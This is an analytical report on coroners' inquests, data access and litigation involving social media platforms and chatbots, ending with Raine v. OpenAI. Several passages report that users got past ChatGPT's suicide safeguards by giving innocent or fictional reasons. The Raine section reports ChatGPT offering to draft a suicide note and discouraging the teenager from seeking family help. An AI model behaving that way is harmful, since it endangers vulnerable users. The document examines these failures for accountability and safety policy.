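The coroner found that algorithms had sent a vulnerable girl binges of harmful material, but his six concerns omit this, the most worrying part of his findings. The only concern about algorithms is that they delivered content alongside adverts, which a company could answer by describing its advertising rules. None of the six required a company to say whether another 14-year-old could still have the same experience.

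All five recipients replied, and the judiciary published the letters alongside Walker's *Molly Russell* (2022). Meta's *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2022) mostly describes features that Meta already had or was testing. For example, users under 16 started with a stricter filter on sensitive recommendations, and teenagers who dwelt on one type of content in the "Explore" section got a notification suggesting another topic, which at least addressed the binges. Meta made no new commitment with a date. On parental controls, it cited official guidance that constant monitoring can harm a child's sense of privacy, which is a reasonable point but also a convenient one for Meta.

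Pinterest went further. In Pinterest's *Regulation 28 Report concerning Molly Russell* (2022), the company committed itself to five actions by the end of 2023:

- finding ways to show teenagers less depressive content, such as not offering "more like this" after a teenager has viewed some
- enforcing its self-harm policy more strictly, starting with removing references to self-harm or suicide in artwork, memes and jokes
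- hiring an outside service to test how well its moderation worked
- consulting mental health experts about the help it offered to people who searched for such content
- continuing to work on checking users' ages

The first two are specific enough for an outsider to test. The third is close to the independent check that PFD reports normally lack, but Pinterest did not say it would publish the results. The company also rejected separate platforms for adults and children, arguing that it would face the same moderation problems on both and that some adults are vulnerable too.

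Snap (2022) said that Snapchat's design already limited the spread of harmful content and that it would add more parental controls "in the coming months". It argued that Apple's and Google's app stores were the best place to check ages, and that phone sellers and mobile networks could also help. Snap may be right, but it was also shifting responsibility to other organisations, which Baker and colleagues found in many replies from health services.

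Twitter replied in February 2023, after the coroner had given it more time. In *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2023), the company said it could not consider the evidence because it had not been an "Interested Person", meaning someone with a right to take part in the inquest. It listed existing measures, cited research that 98% of its users were adults, and argued that teenagers could get support from adults on a shared platform. A company that has seen only a short list of concerns can learn very little about what its product did, and an AI developer would be in the same position if it received a PFD report after an inquest in which it had played no part.

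Molly's father, Ian Russell, thought the replies, particularly Meta's, showed a "business as usual" approach, according to LBC's *Responses to coroner call to prevent future deaths ‘underwhelming’*. Molly Rose Foundation's *MRF Comments On Social Media Responses To Prevention Of Future Deaths Report* questioned whether the companies were even trying to comply with the existing code on children's data. Russell and the foundation were campaigning for stricter regulation, but the companies' letters largely support their criticisms, with Pinterest's a partial exception. Pinterest had disclosed its data early and admitted fault in court, so its better reply may have had more to do with how it was already behaving than with the coroner's report.

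### What changed because of the inquest

Molly's death led to more changes than the inquest did. Parenting for a Digital Future (2022), a blog at the London School of Economics, links Instagram's best-known changes to the initial public outcry over her death. In the government's reply, the culture secretary, Donelan (2022), shows that much of the legislation was already under way.

| Change | Timing | Link to the inquest |
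|---|---|---|
| Instagram banned graphic self-harm images and made other self-harm content harder to find | Before the hearing | None. It followed the public outcry |
| The Online Safety Bill gave platforms duties to protect children and made Ofcom their regulator | Introduced in March 2022, six months before the hearing | None. The government had already planned it |
| The government added an offence of encouraging self-harm and made large platforms publish summaries of their risk assessments | Announced by December 2022 | Possible, but the government did not claim one |
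| Pinterest tightened its self-harm policy and promised to limit depressive content for teenagers | December 2022 | Direct. Pinterest presented these as its response to the report |
| Ofcom gained the power to obtain a dead child's data for a coroner | In the Online Safety Act, October 2023 | Plausible, because the inquest had shown the need |

Parliament was already considering a bill for an independent regulator when the coroner called for one. Molly's family had been campaigning long before the hearing and had welcomed the government's first plans for a regulator in 2019. The inquest may have made it harder for ministers to weaken the bill, but the dates alone can't show that it did.

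The power to obtain data is the most plausible legal result of the Molly Russell inquest. Her family had waited years for Meta's records, and the coroner's report asked the government to look at how platforms retained what children had viewed. But *Coroners* (Davies-Jones, 2024), a parliamentary answer by the justice minister, describes the power without connecting it to Molly's case.

It is even harder to show that the products became safer. In November 2023 the Molly Rose Foundation's *Preventable Yet Pervasive* (2023) reported that suicide and self-harm content was still on Instagram, TikTok and Pinterest. The study came out shortly before Pinterest's own deadline, so it does not fairly test whether Pinterest kept its promises. A later Molly Rose Foundation study (2025) looked at decisions about such content that platforms had reported to the European Commission. X (formerly Twitter) accounted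 for 0.13% of the decisions and Snapchat for 0.04%. The charity doubted whether the two companies' data were reliable and wanted regulators to ask whether they were doing enough. A small share could mean that a platform removes too little, or that it has less harmful content to remove.

### The 2023 report about a suicide forum

Fourteen months after the Russell report, another London coroner reported on a 43-year-old woman who had died by suicide in May 2021 after researching it online (Rogers, 2023, *Chloe Macdermott*). One of his concerns was a forum whose users encouraged one another to die. It had no age restrictions, no effective moderation and no prominent links to sources of help. He sent the report to three government departments, Ofcom, Google, Amazon and two police bodies, but not to whoever ran the forum.

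Google replied on the 56th day. Google's *Regulation 28* (2024) points out that the coroner's report did not make clear whether Macdermott had used Google's search engine. The company nevertheless said that it ranked such forums low in suicide-related searches, showed the Samaritans' phone number to people who searched for this forum, and did not suggest its name as people typed. Google said that it had added some of its measures since her death but did not say which, so it is unclear whether the report prompted any of them. It also said that it removed individual pages, not whole sites, when it received a valid legal request.

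The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024) replied for the government and relied on the Online Safety Act, which had become law two months before the coroner wrote. The Act's main duties were not yet in force. The department said that once they were, Ofcom would be able to ask a court to make internet providers block a site that refused to comply.

Ofcom opened a case against a suicide forum in April 2025, according to its *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025). Ofcom has not named the forum, but it is probably the one in the coroner's report. In May 2026 Ofcom found that the provider had broken the law and fined it £950,000. The forum had tried to block British visitors, but Ofcom found the block ineffective and inconsistent.

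The forum then blocked most British users properly, and in July Ofcom announced that it had no legal options left. *Ofcom says no further legal action after forum geoblock* (Bennett, 2026) reported that people in Britain could still reach the site through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises where they are. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, explained that Ofcom can seek a court order only while a site is breaking the law. A site that blocks British users is no longer doing so, even if it could easily let them back in. The government had told the coroner that court orders were the remedy for such sites, but when Ofcom wanted one, it could not get it.

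The Russell report set a loose pattern in which coroners wrote to large technology companies and the companies answered, mostly by describing what they already did. The government pointed to the same legislation both times. Ofcom's fine came five years after Macdermott's death, and her coroner's warning was one of many. Holyrood's *Bereaved families call for inquiry into UK government failures over pro-suicide forums* describes a report that counted 45 coroners' warnings to three government departments about pro-suicide forums and a means of suicide discussed on them.

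### Luca Cella Walker and ChatGPT

Luca, a sixth-form student from Yateley in Hampshire, died on 4 May 2025. Patient Safety Learning's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT* summarises press coverage of the inquest, held at Winchester Coroner's Court in March 2026.

Police found the conversation on Luca's phone. Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide*, a machine-written summary of news reports, states that he was using ChatGPT at around 12:30 a.m. and left farewell messages for family and friends. His parents told the court they had not known he was struggling.

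Detective Sergeant Garry Knight told the court that ChatGPT had a safety prompt urging users to seek help, but that they could get past it by giving an innocent reason for the question. ChatGPT had then given information it should have withheld. The inquest recorded Luca's death as suicide.

The court heard this evidence ten months after Luca died, far sooner than in Molly's case, because the police did not have to wait for a company to disclose it. But the police could not tell from the phone whether OpenAI's software had flagged the conversation, or what age it had assigned to Luca.

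Molly's coroner had to judge how months of posts had affected her state of mind. On the reported evidence, the main issue in Luca's case was that a single safeguard failed on a particular night, which is much easier for a developer to reproduce and fix.

OpenAI said it was updating ChatGPT to detect distress better and direct people to support. It is hard to tell from that statement whether the same excuse would still work. A PFD report would have put more pressure on OpenAI to give details.

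### Whether Luca's coroner could have acted

Reportedly, the coroner was concerned about AI but felt unable to act. Whether he could have acted depends on what kind of action he meant.

If he meant that he could not order OpenAI to change ChatGPT, he was right, but he did not need that power to write a PFD report. Knight's evidence seems easily enough to raise a concern about further deaths, because if a 16-year-old could get past the safeguard with a simple excuse, other people could too.

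He may have thought OpenAI was out of reach because it is an American company. But the Russell report went to addresses in California, and Meta, Pinterest and Snap all replied within the 56 days. Meta replied through its Irish subsidiary, which runs Instagram in the UK.

Doubt about ChatGPT's part in the death would not have stopped him either, since the Macdermott report went to Google even though it did not establish that Macdermott had used Google's search engine.

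A better argument for not writing is that, by OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT had improved a lot since Luca died, and a coroner could have considered that enough. But deciding that nobody needed to act is different from being unable to act. It would also have been a generous reading of the evidence, since OpenAI described its improvements as still in progress. The coroner could have asked the company whether the excuse Luca used still worked.

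He could lawfully have decided against a report, but he did have the power to write one.

### Charlotte Leader

A 2025 inquest in Bolton had a record of Charlotte Leader's ChatGPT use but could not establish how she had died. Leader, who was 23, had probably been dead for about a year when a welfare check found her, after her housing provider could not get into her flat. According to Particle.news' *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death*, the last activity recorded on her phone was on 30 July 2024, when she messaged ChatGPT asking for help. Police said she had no other contacts. They found no evidence of drugs or clear suicidal intent, and the pathologist could not determine the cause of death, so the coroner recorded an open conclusion.

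The messages helped to date her death, but they cannot show that ChatGPT contributed to it, because nobody knows what she died of. A list of deaths "involving" AI could include hers purely because of when she sent the messages. Even so, if ChatGPT had responded badly to a request for help from someone so isolated, a coroner could have raised that in a PFD report.

### Whether any coroner has reported to an AI developer

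No PFD report to OpenAI was publicly known by December 2026, from Luca's inquest or any other. No coroner in any country was known to have formally reported to a developer about its chatbot. Such a report may exist without being publicly known, because reports in England and Wales appear late and sometimes with details removed, and many other countries publish far fewer coroners' findings.

Coroners have written to companies that develop AI, including Meta and Google, but about social media and search. The closest known case is *Leo Barber* (Gritt, 2025), a report sent to Google's UK managing director in October 2025, but it was not about a chatbot either.

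## The Leo Barber inquest, the Adams killing and access to a dead person's records

Police found Luca Cella Walker's ChatGPT conversation because they could open his phone. When investigators can't open a phone, the only other copy is usually on the company's servers, often in the United States. In London, a coroner asked for a 16-year-old's Google data and received nothing. In Connecticut, the family of a woman killed by her son has recovered only some of his conversations with ChatGPT.

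### Leo Barber and the data Google did not provide

Leo Barber, from south London, died by suicide in November 2023 after his mental health deteriorated severely. He had joined an online forum where people discussed suicide. The assistant coroner, Edmund Gritt, concluded in September 2025 that the forum had probably reinforced Leo's decision and so contributed to his death.

Gritt asked Ofcom to use section 101 of the Online Safety Act, which lets the regulator demand information about a dead child's use of an online service. Google supplied nothing. As Gritt understood the company's position, the data belonged to Google LLC, an American company outside the jurisdiction of England and Wales, and US law prohibited it from complying. Police could examine Leo's accounts only because his parents gave them what they believed were his usernames and passwords. Gritt wrote that without this "happenstance"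 his investigation would have been frustrated and incomplete.

In his PFD report to Google, the coroner reasoned that inquests, taken together, reduce the risk of future deaths, so anything that frustrates them increases that risk. This assumes that inquests do prevent deaths, and there is little evidence for that. But a coroner needs only a concern about a risk to make a PFD report, and investigators have to be able to see a fault before anyone can ask a company to fix it.

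Gritt may have sent his report to the wrong person. He took no view on whether Google was right about US law, but if it was, Google's UK managing director could do little about it. British ministers could at least negotiate with the US government. Gritt sent copies to Ofcom and two police forces, but not to any government department.

Google (2025) replied the day before the deadline. The company explained that the Stored Communications Act, the US law that restricts when a provider may disclose the content of users' stored communications, has only limited exceptions, and that it did not think any of them applied. It was discussing the problem with Ofcom and the government's science and technology department. In the meantime, it listed three routes that remained open:

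- Users can choose in advance who will receive parts of their data if they die, through a tool called Inactive Account Manager.
- Police investigating a crime can use the UK and US governments' legal assistance treaty, or a newer agreement under the CLOUD Act, a US law on access to data across borders.
- Relatives or administrators of the dead person's estate can apply for a US court order, for which Google provides a template.

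These would rarely help a coroner. Few 16-year-olds in a crisis will have named someone to receive their data, and most suicides do not lead to a criminal investigation. The court order is more realistic, but it makes bereaved parents go to court in another country for evidence that the coroner is supposed to collect. It would also fail if the parents did not want anyone to see the records.

### What coroners can demand

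Schedule 5 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 allows coroners in England and Wales to order a person or organisation to produce documents, whether the person who died was an adult or a child. The law firm Bevan Brittan (2025) quotes official guidance acknowledging that coroners had often struggled to work out which company to write to about social media and how to word the request.

Since April 2024 a senior coroner investigating a child's death has been able to go through Ofcom instead. Ofcom can then send the service a coroner information notice, an order to supply information about:

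- the content the child encountered
- how the child came to encounter it
- how the child interacted with it
- anything the child created or uploaded

The second item is the most useful for improving products because it can cover a platform's algorithms as well as the child's choices. Ofcom can also ask about a living person's account if it is connected with the death, such as that of someone who bullied the child.

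An information notice is no use if the company has already deleted the data, and Ofcom (2025) warned that some platforms automatically delete a user's data after a period of inactivity. Since 30 September 2025, Ofcom has therefore had to issue a data preservation notice when a coroner gives it the child's name, date of birth, known email addresses and the services of interest. The service must keep the data for a year, and Ofcom can extend this by six months. Anyone who deletes the data to keep it from the investigation commits a crime.

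A preservation notice does not give the coroner the data; getting it requires a separate request. But a preservation notice is faster than an information notice, because Ofcom sends it in final form straight away, whereas it generally sends companies a draft of an information notice first (Ofcom, 2025).

The coroner still has to think of asking. Jools' Law, section 247 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, is meant to make the request automatic. It is named after Julian "Jools" Sweeney, who died in 2022 aged 14 and whose mother, Ellen Roome, campaigned for it. Coroners in England and Wales will have to notify Ofcom within five working days of learning that a child aged 5 to 17 has died, unless the death needs no investigation or the coroner is satisfied that the child's online data is irrelevant.

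In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the ministers responsible for the bill said regulations would specify which kinds of service should receive a preservation notice when the coroner does not know which services the child used. This could matter a lot for chatbots, because parents who did not know their child used one cannot tell the coroner its name.

The new duty was not yet in force in late July 2026, according to Doughty Street Chambers (2026). The only part of section 247 in force then was a technical provision that lets the regulations refer to documents that change over time, such as research on which services are popular with children.

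Jools' Law will also shorten the initial retention period for coroners' cases in England and Wales from a year to six months. That is reasonable if notices go out after nearly every investigated death of a child, since much of the data will be irrelevant. But the average inquest takes longer than six months, so coroners will often need to ask for an extension before the hearing.

Parents can also approach a company themselves. Ofcom has consulted on guidance about how services should treat bereaved parents, and proposed that each service have a named team or person to handle complaints and a clear time limit for replying.

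### Why Ofcom's figures show no refusals

In reply to a freedom of information request, Ofcom (2026) gave the number of requests it had received from coroners up to 29 May 2026:

| Period | Requests for information | Requests to preserve data |
|---|---|---|
| April to December 2024 | 4 | Not yet available |
| 2025 | 2 | 26, all after 30 September |
| January to 29 May 2026 | 7 | 93 |
| Total | 13 | 119 |

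Ofcom recorded that services had complied with all 119 preservation requests and had answered all 13 information requests at least in part. These figures are hard to reconcile with the Barber case. The 13 information requests include one from South London, Gritt's area, in 2025.

Google may have objected to a draft notice, and Ofcom may then have decided not to issue the final one, so there would have been no refusal to record. In its letter, Google wrote that it had told Ofcom it could not comply with any formal notice, "if one had been issued". By 18 November 2025 Ofcom had issued seven information notices in draft but only six in final form. The South London request that Ofcom counted as answered could have gone to another company or concerned another child. Ofcom does not name the companies, so this is a guess.

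If the guess is right, the figures show only that companies comply with the notices Ofcom finalises. A count of the requests Ofcom has abandoned because a company cited foreign law would be more useful.

The figures also don't show how many children's deaths they cover. Ofcom appears to count each service separately, so a coroner who asks about four apps may be counted as making four requests. All four of the 2024 information requests came from Greater Lincolnshire in the same month. The preservation requests came from 18 coroner areas. There were 44 in March 2026 and none in April or May, and Ofcom gave no reason for the drop.

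It is also unclear whether any of the notices went to an AI developer. Ofcom (2026) declined to say how often it had requested users' prompts or chatbots' replies from generative AI companies, because finding out would take more than 18 hours of staff time.

In Molly Rose Foundation's letter to the justice minister, *Extending the Duty of Candour to tech companies*, bereaved parents, charities and academics ask the government to extend to technology companies a duty of candour planned for public bodies. Companies would then have to volunteer information, which might have shortened the dispute over Molly Russell's data. If Google was right about US law, the duty would not have released Leo's messages, but it could have required the company to volunteer other relevant records.

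### What happened when nobody obtained the data

Jools Sweeney's first inquest, in September 2022, lasted less than half an hour. A detective with no training in digital forensics had looked through his phone by hand. She had asked TikTok for data, but the company declined to provide it without a court order, which she could not get because she was not investigating a serious enough crime. The coroner never contacted TikTok.

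Roome spent years investigating for herself. She found two more TikTok accounts that she believed were her son's, and data suggesting that he had logged in about 30 times a day. TikTok told the High Court that it had deleted certain behavioural data under its normal retention policy before anyone notified it of the death. It still had the login records and lists of videos Jools had liked, but these reveal only part of what TikTok had shown him.

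In July 2026, in *R (Roome) v Senior Coroner for Gloucestershire*, Warby and Williams (2026) quashed the findings of the first inquest and ordered a new one. The judges emphasised that only some of the unexplored evidence concerned TikTok. The police had also not interviewed some witnesses, and there were signs that a fraudster had contacted Jools on Instagram. The judges noted that coroners already had powers to demand relevant evidence, so the first coroner could have tried to get TikTok's data without Jools' Law.

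Lawyers disagree somewhat about how far the judgment reaches. The barrister Ferguson (2026), in *When a Person's Digital Life Becomes Evidence*, thinks it probably won't lead to many new inquests, because the original investigation had so many gaps. Doughty Street Chambers also cautions against generalising from the case, but argues that coroners will find it hard to justify not asking for online data, because they can't know whether it would help until they see it.

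Asking for more data would create work that coroners are poorly equipped to do. They would need to identify the right accounts, then read and understand what could be a very large amount of material.

### Which chatbots and which deaths the powers cover

Coroner information notices and preservation notices are mainly for services regulated by the Online Safety Act, and some chatbots fall outside it. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act does not cover a chatbot if all of the following are true:

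- Users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other.
- The chatbot does not search multiple websites or databases to answer them.
- It cannot generate pornography.

Gordons' *Chatbots and the Online Safety Act* (2024), a law firm's summary of an earlier Ofcom letter, says that the Act covers services where users share AI-generated content with each other. That would include many apps for making and sharing chatbot characters. ChatGPT can search the web, which suggests that at least part of it counts as a search service, but MLex reported that an Ofcom official had placed ChatGPT in a grey area.

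These distinctions have little to do with how much a coroner could learn from the logs. A companion app with no web search or sharing could hold months of a teenager's private conversations and still be outside the Act. Ministers acknowledged the gap in March 2026 and proposed a power to bring such services under the Act through regulations. That power would help coroners only if the regulations also let Ofcom require the services to preserve dead children's data and hand it over.

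Neither power covers the death of an adult, whichever chatbot the person used. A coroner can still send a Schedule 5 notice directly to the developer, but Ofcom cannot order the developer to keep the data in the meantime, and an American developer could give the same answer as Google. This is a large gap, since several of the people known to have died after chatbot conversations were adults, including Sophie Rottenberg.

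A similar problem arises when the chatbot user has killed someone else. The public inquiry into the murder of three girls at a dance class in Southport in 2024 wanted information about the attacker's use of social media, and found that section 101 was not enough. According to Kingsley Napley's *The Southport Inquiry recommends extending powers under the Online Safety Act* (2026), the inquiry recommended that coroners and public inquiries be able to request perpetrators' data through Ofcom.

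### The Adams killing

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former marketing executive, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then himself. He had come to believe that she was spying on him and trying to poison him. ChatGPT had agreed with many of his suspicions in conversations he had posted online.

Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft that December. According to Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*, the estate's complaint accuses OpenAI of withholding the complete chat history and citing a separate confidentiality agreement as the reason. dev.ua's *OpenAI refuses to release full ChatGPT chat history after user commits suicide* reports that the family had recovered only some of the chats. The estate believes the most recent chats may show how ChatGPT pushed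 Soelberg towards violence.

The missing chats could also help OpenAI's defence, for example if ChatGPT had urged Soelberg to see a doctor. An investigator should not rely on the published conversations, because Soelberg chose which ones to post and probably left out replies that he found unhelpful or embarrassing.

OpenAI took a different approach when Adam Raine's parents sued. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company relied on a "full reading of his chat history" to argue that ChatGPT had not caused his death. The two cases differ legally, because Raine's parents were suing over the user's own death, while Adams's estate does not represent Soelberg. But if a developer can choose when to use the whole log, it has an unfair advantage over families who have only part of it.

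### How US law treats a dead user's messages

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, long before chatbots, to protect messages held by companies that carry or store them for other people. A provider may disclose their content if the sender or recipient consents, and police can obtain it with a warrant. An ordinary subpoena in a civil case is not one of the exceptions. The options therefore depend on who is asking:

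| Who wants the log | Likely route | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| US police | A search warrant | They need evidence of a crime, and may close the case if the killer is dead |
| The user's estate | Consent on the user's behalf, often with a court order | Cost, delay and proving who represents the estate |
| A victim's estate | Discovery in a lawsuit against the developer | The developer may argue that the user never consented |
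| A British coroner | A direct request, or Ofcom if the user was a child | The developer may say that US law forbids disclosure |

Massachusetts's highest court held in 2017 that the representatives of a dead man's estate could consent on his behalf to Yahoo disclosing his emails. Under that reasoning, Soelberg's estate could consent to the release of his chats, but Adams's estate could not.

Adams's estate would therefore have to rely on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand relevant documents from the other. American courts have already ordered OpenAI to disclose chat logs in discovery. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), a judge in a copyright case brought by newspapers required the company to hand over 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. A protective order limited what the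 newspapers could do with them.

That precedent only partly helps a bereaved family. The newspapers wanted a large sample of conversations and did not need to know who wrote them, whereas people investigating a death need a particular person's log. Discovery also starts only after somebody sues, and a protective order may stop the family from telling other developers what it has learned.

It is debatable whether the Stored Communications Act should apply to chatbots as it does to email. An email provider carries messages between other people, but a chatbot developer's own system receives the user's messages and answers them. One could argue that the developer is therefore the recipient and can itself consent to disclosure. A developer might answer that users expect their conversations to be private and that the company only stores them.

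MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that a user had agreed, by accepting its terms and privacy policy, that the company might disclose her prompts to third parties. If that counts as consent, it is harder to argue that a dead user's logs should stay private because the user never agreed to any disclosure. A court could still find such general wording too vague to count as consent under the Act.

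In December 2026 OpenAI lost a related argument about the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia are suing the company in California, and OpenAI had asked the court to keep the shooter's conversations sealed. The lawyer Lee explains in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (2026) that OpenAI cited the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, among other grounds.

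Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the request on December 3. She found that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons for secrecy, and noted that the media had already published many of the messages, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026). She allowed the parties to redact only narrow categories, such as guidance on making weapons and some identifying details.

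Refusenik's *Federal Judge Forces OpenAI to Reveal Massacre Chatbot Records* (2026) reports that the judge ordered the court to publish on December 8 the complaints and legal briefs that quote the conversations. This is narrower than headlines about releasing the logs suggest. The plaintiffs already had that material. The ruling may let other developers and the public read it, but it does not help a coroner or family who has not obtained the log.

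### Deleted chats and a bankrupt developer

A developer may no longer have the whole conversation by the time somebody asks for it. OpenAI says it schedules ChatGPT conversations that users delete for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep them. It also normally keeps temporary chats, which do not appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days.

If someone deletes a conversation on the night they die, an investigator has about a month to save it. A notice under Jools' Law could arrive in time if the user was a child and the notice went to the right developer. But Rottenberg's parents learned about her conversations months after her death. If she had deleted them, OpenAI would probably have erased its copy before anyone knew to ask for it.

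A court can suspend these deletions. In the newspapers' copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including deleted ones. The Decoder reported that the order worried users about their privacy. It was in force when Soelberg died, so OpenAI should have kept even the chats he had deleted shortly before his death. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the newspapers have asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversations it should have preserved.

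Preserving a person's data quickly after their death would be better than keeping everyone's deleted chats indefinitely, which would override the wishes of hundreds of millions of people in order to preserve evidence about a few. Coroners or police would need a contact at each developer who can act within days, including when the user was an adult.

Logs can also pass to a new owner when a developer goes out of business. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the states objected to including the conversations in the sale. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. Character.AI said the buyer will receive user data, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

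The exception protects children's privacy, but if the old company closes and nobody is responsible for the children's data, investigators may be unable to find out what its chatbots said to a child who died. The court could avoid this by having an independent custodian keep the relevant logs, with no right to use them commercially. The custodian would also need the technical records and documentation, because the staff who understood the company's safety flags may have left.

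### Whose privacy is at stake

Someone who has died cannot object to others reading what they told a chatbot, and British data protection law protects only living people. A teenager might have written about their sexuality, or about being afraid of a parent who is now asking for the chat log.

One reason to let a coroner read the log before the family does is that the coroner could check whether the family should see everything, and could investigate if the log contained an allegation against a family member. Google's US court order instead gives the records to relatives or the estate.

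The logs also contain information about users' friends, former partners and colleagues, who are usually still alive and never agreed to appear in the conversation. Soelberg's chats were partly about his mother. Her estate has a strong claim to know what ChatGPT told him about her, even though the conversations were his.

Giving investigators access to dead people's chats could also affect living users. If people knew that investigators might read their conversations, some would stop confiding in chatbots. That could hurt them if the chatbot was giving them good advice, or help them if they confided in a person instead. But the change would probably be modest, because anyone who can unlock a dead person's phone can already read the chats stored on it. Companies also commonly warn in their privacy policies that they may disclose data to comply with the law, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy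 Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* points out.

Developers could let adults choose who may see their conversations after they die, as Google does for some of its users' data. Families should normally have to respect that choice. The choice should carry less weight when a confidential official investigation seeks access, because the conversations may reveal a fault that endangers other users.

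Reading and publishing the logs threatens privacy much more than preserving them does. Investigators could therefore preserve everything promptly, let only a few people read it, and publish only what developers need to find the same fault. For example, they could report that a chatbot complied with a dangerous request on the third attempt, and publish nothing else the user told it. This would protect the dead person's privacy better than a lawsuit in which both sides quote long passages in public filings.

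### What a usable disclosure would contain

Even a complete transcript would not tell an investigator everything that influenced the chatbot's replies. Ofcom's preservation notices cover content, metadata, searches, friend lists and the channels a child followed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted statement on consultation on data preservation notices*. That list suits social media better than chatbots. For a chatbot, the developer should also provide:

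- **The full conversation:** every message with its time, including deleted and temporary chats, uploaded files, and replies that the user asked the chatbot to regenerate.
- **The model version:** exactly which model produced each reply, since a service may update its model or switch between models during a conversation.
- **The system instructions:** the hidden text that tells the model how to behave. On a service with chatbot characters, this includes the description of the character and who wrote it.
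- **The memory:** anything the system had stored from earlier conversations and could use in later ones. Without it, a reply may seem to come from nowhere.
- **The safety records:** the software's flags and severity ratings, any human review, and what the company did.
- **The account settings:** the user's stated and estimated age, any parental controls, and which safeguards were switched on.

The developer should also keep a working copy of the model. Chatbots can give different answers to the same message, so investigators would need to repeat a conversation many times to find out whether a dangerous reply was typical or rare.

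Coroners may already be able to ask for some of these records under section 101. A chatbot's instructions and memory affect what it writes, so they arguably count as information about how a child came to encounter its replies.

The Stored Communications Act is also much less strict about records other than message contents. A developer that believed it could not release a conversation might still be able to tell a coroner which model the person had used, whether its software had flagged the messages, and whether anyone at the company had read them.

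## Raine v. OpenAI and the question of what caused a death

Adam Raine's parents have evidence that coroners rarely see: his conversations with ChatGPT and the risk scores that OpenAI's software assigned to those conversations. They can also ask a court to make the company hand over more. But OpenAI has read the same conversations and denies that ChatGPT caused his death. A chat log can reveal a lot about a product's faults without showing whether the person would otherwise have lived.

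### What the family alleges

Adam, a 16-year-old from southern California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents then searched his phone and found the conversations. On August 26 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the suit as the first of its kind against the company.

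Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the family that October, alleges that Adam started confiding in ChatGPT in late 2024 and by March was using it for an average of 3.7 hours a day. According to the complaint, ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and offered to draft a suicide note. It also discouraged him from turning to his family. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it.

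The family blames OpenAI's decisions as well as ChatGPT's replies. In its early guidelines, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, days before releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI told ChatGPT to give people who discussed suicide a space to feel heard, and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

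The lawyers describe this as removing a rule against discussing suicide, but the early guideline they quote covered only content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. OpenAI could also defend the later instruction, because ending a conversation with someone in crisis may leave that person alone. But a chatbot that keeps talking needs a reliable way to avoid making things worse, and the family alleges that ChatGPT had none.

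According to the family's figures, reported by Tech Policy Press, OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation. The last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm risk. OpenAI could fix the problem of ignored flags by having high-confidence flags alert a human reviewer, but detecting the risk in the photograph would require better image recognition.

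Fortune (2025) reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. These counts are more striking than the previous statistic but less useful, because they don't separate replies that give dangerous information from replies that give a crisis line's number.

The lawyers also identified a weakness in OpenAI's testing that could affect many other users. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent a single message. When OpenAI later tested it with longer conversations, the score fell to 73.5%. The longer tests may also have contained harder requests, so length might not explain the whole drop. But on the day the family sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

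### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. According to Claims Journal (2025), its lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They also said he had told ChatGPT that people had ignored his repeated requests for help. Bloomberg Law quotes the company's claim that he had "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm" for several years before he used ChatGPT.

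OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. It said that its terms forbid using the product for suicide or self-harm, and that he had got past the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as creating a fictional character. It added that he had found information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI system.

If Adam already had the same information from another source, ChatGPT's answers may not have been a but-for cause of his death. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it unlikely that ChatGPT created the risk, but it could still have increased it, and OpenAI's safeguards are meant to protect people with such thoughts. The 100 referrals show that one safeguard often worked, but they also make it harder for OpenAI to argue that its software could not have recognised the danger.

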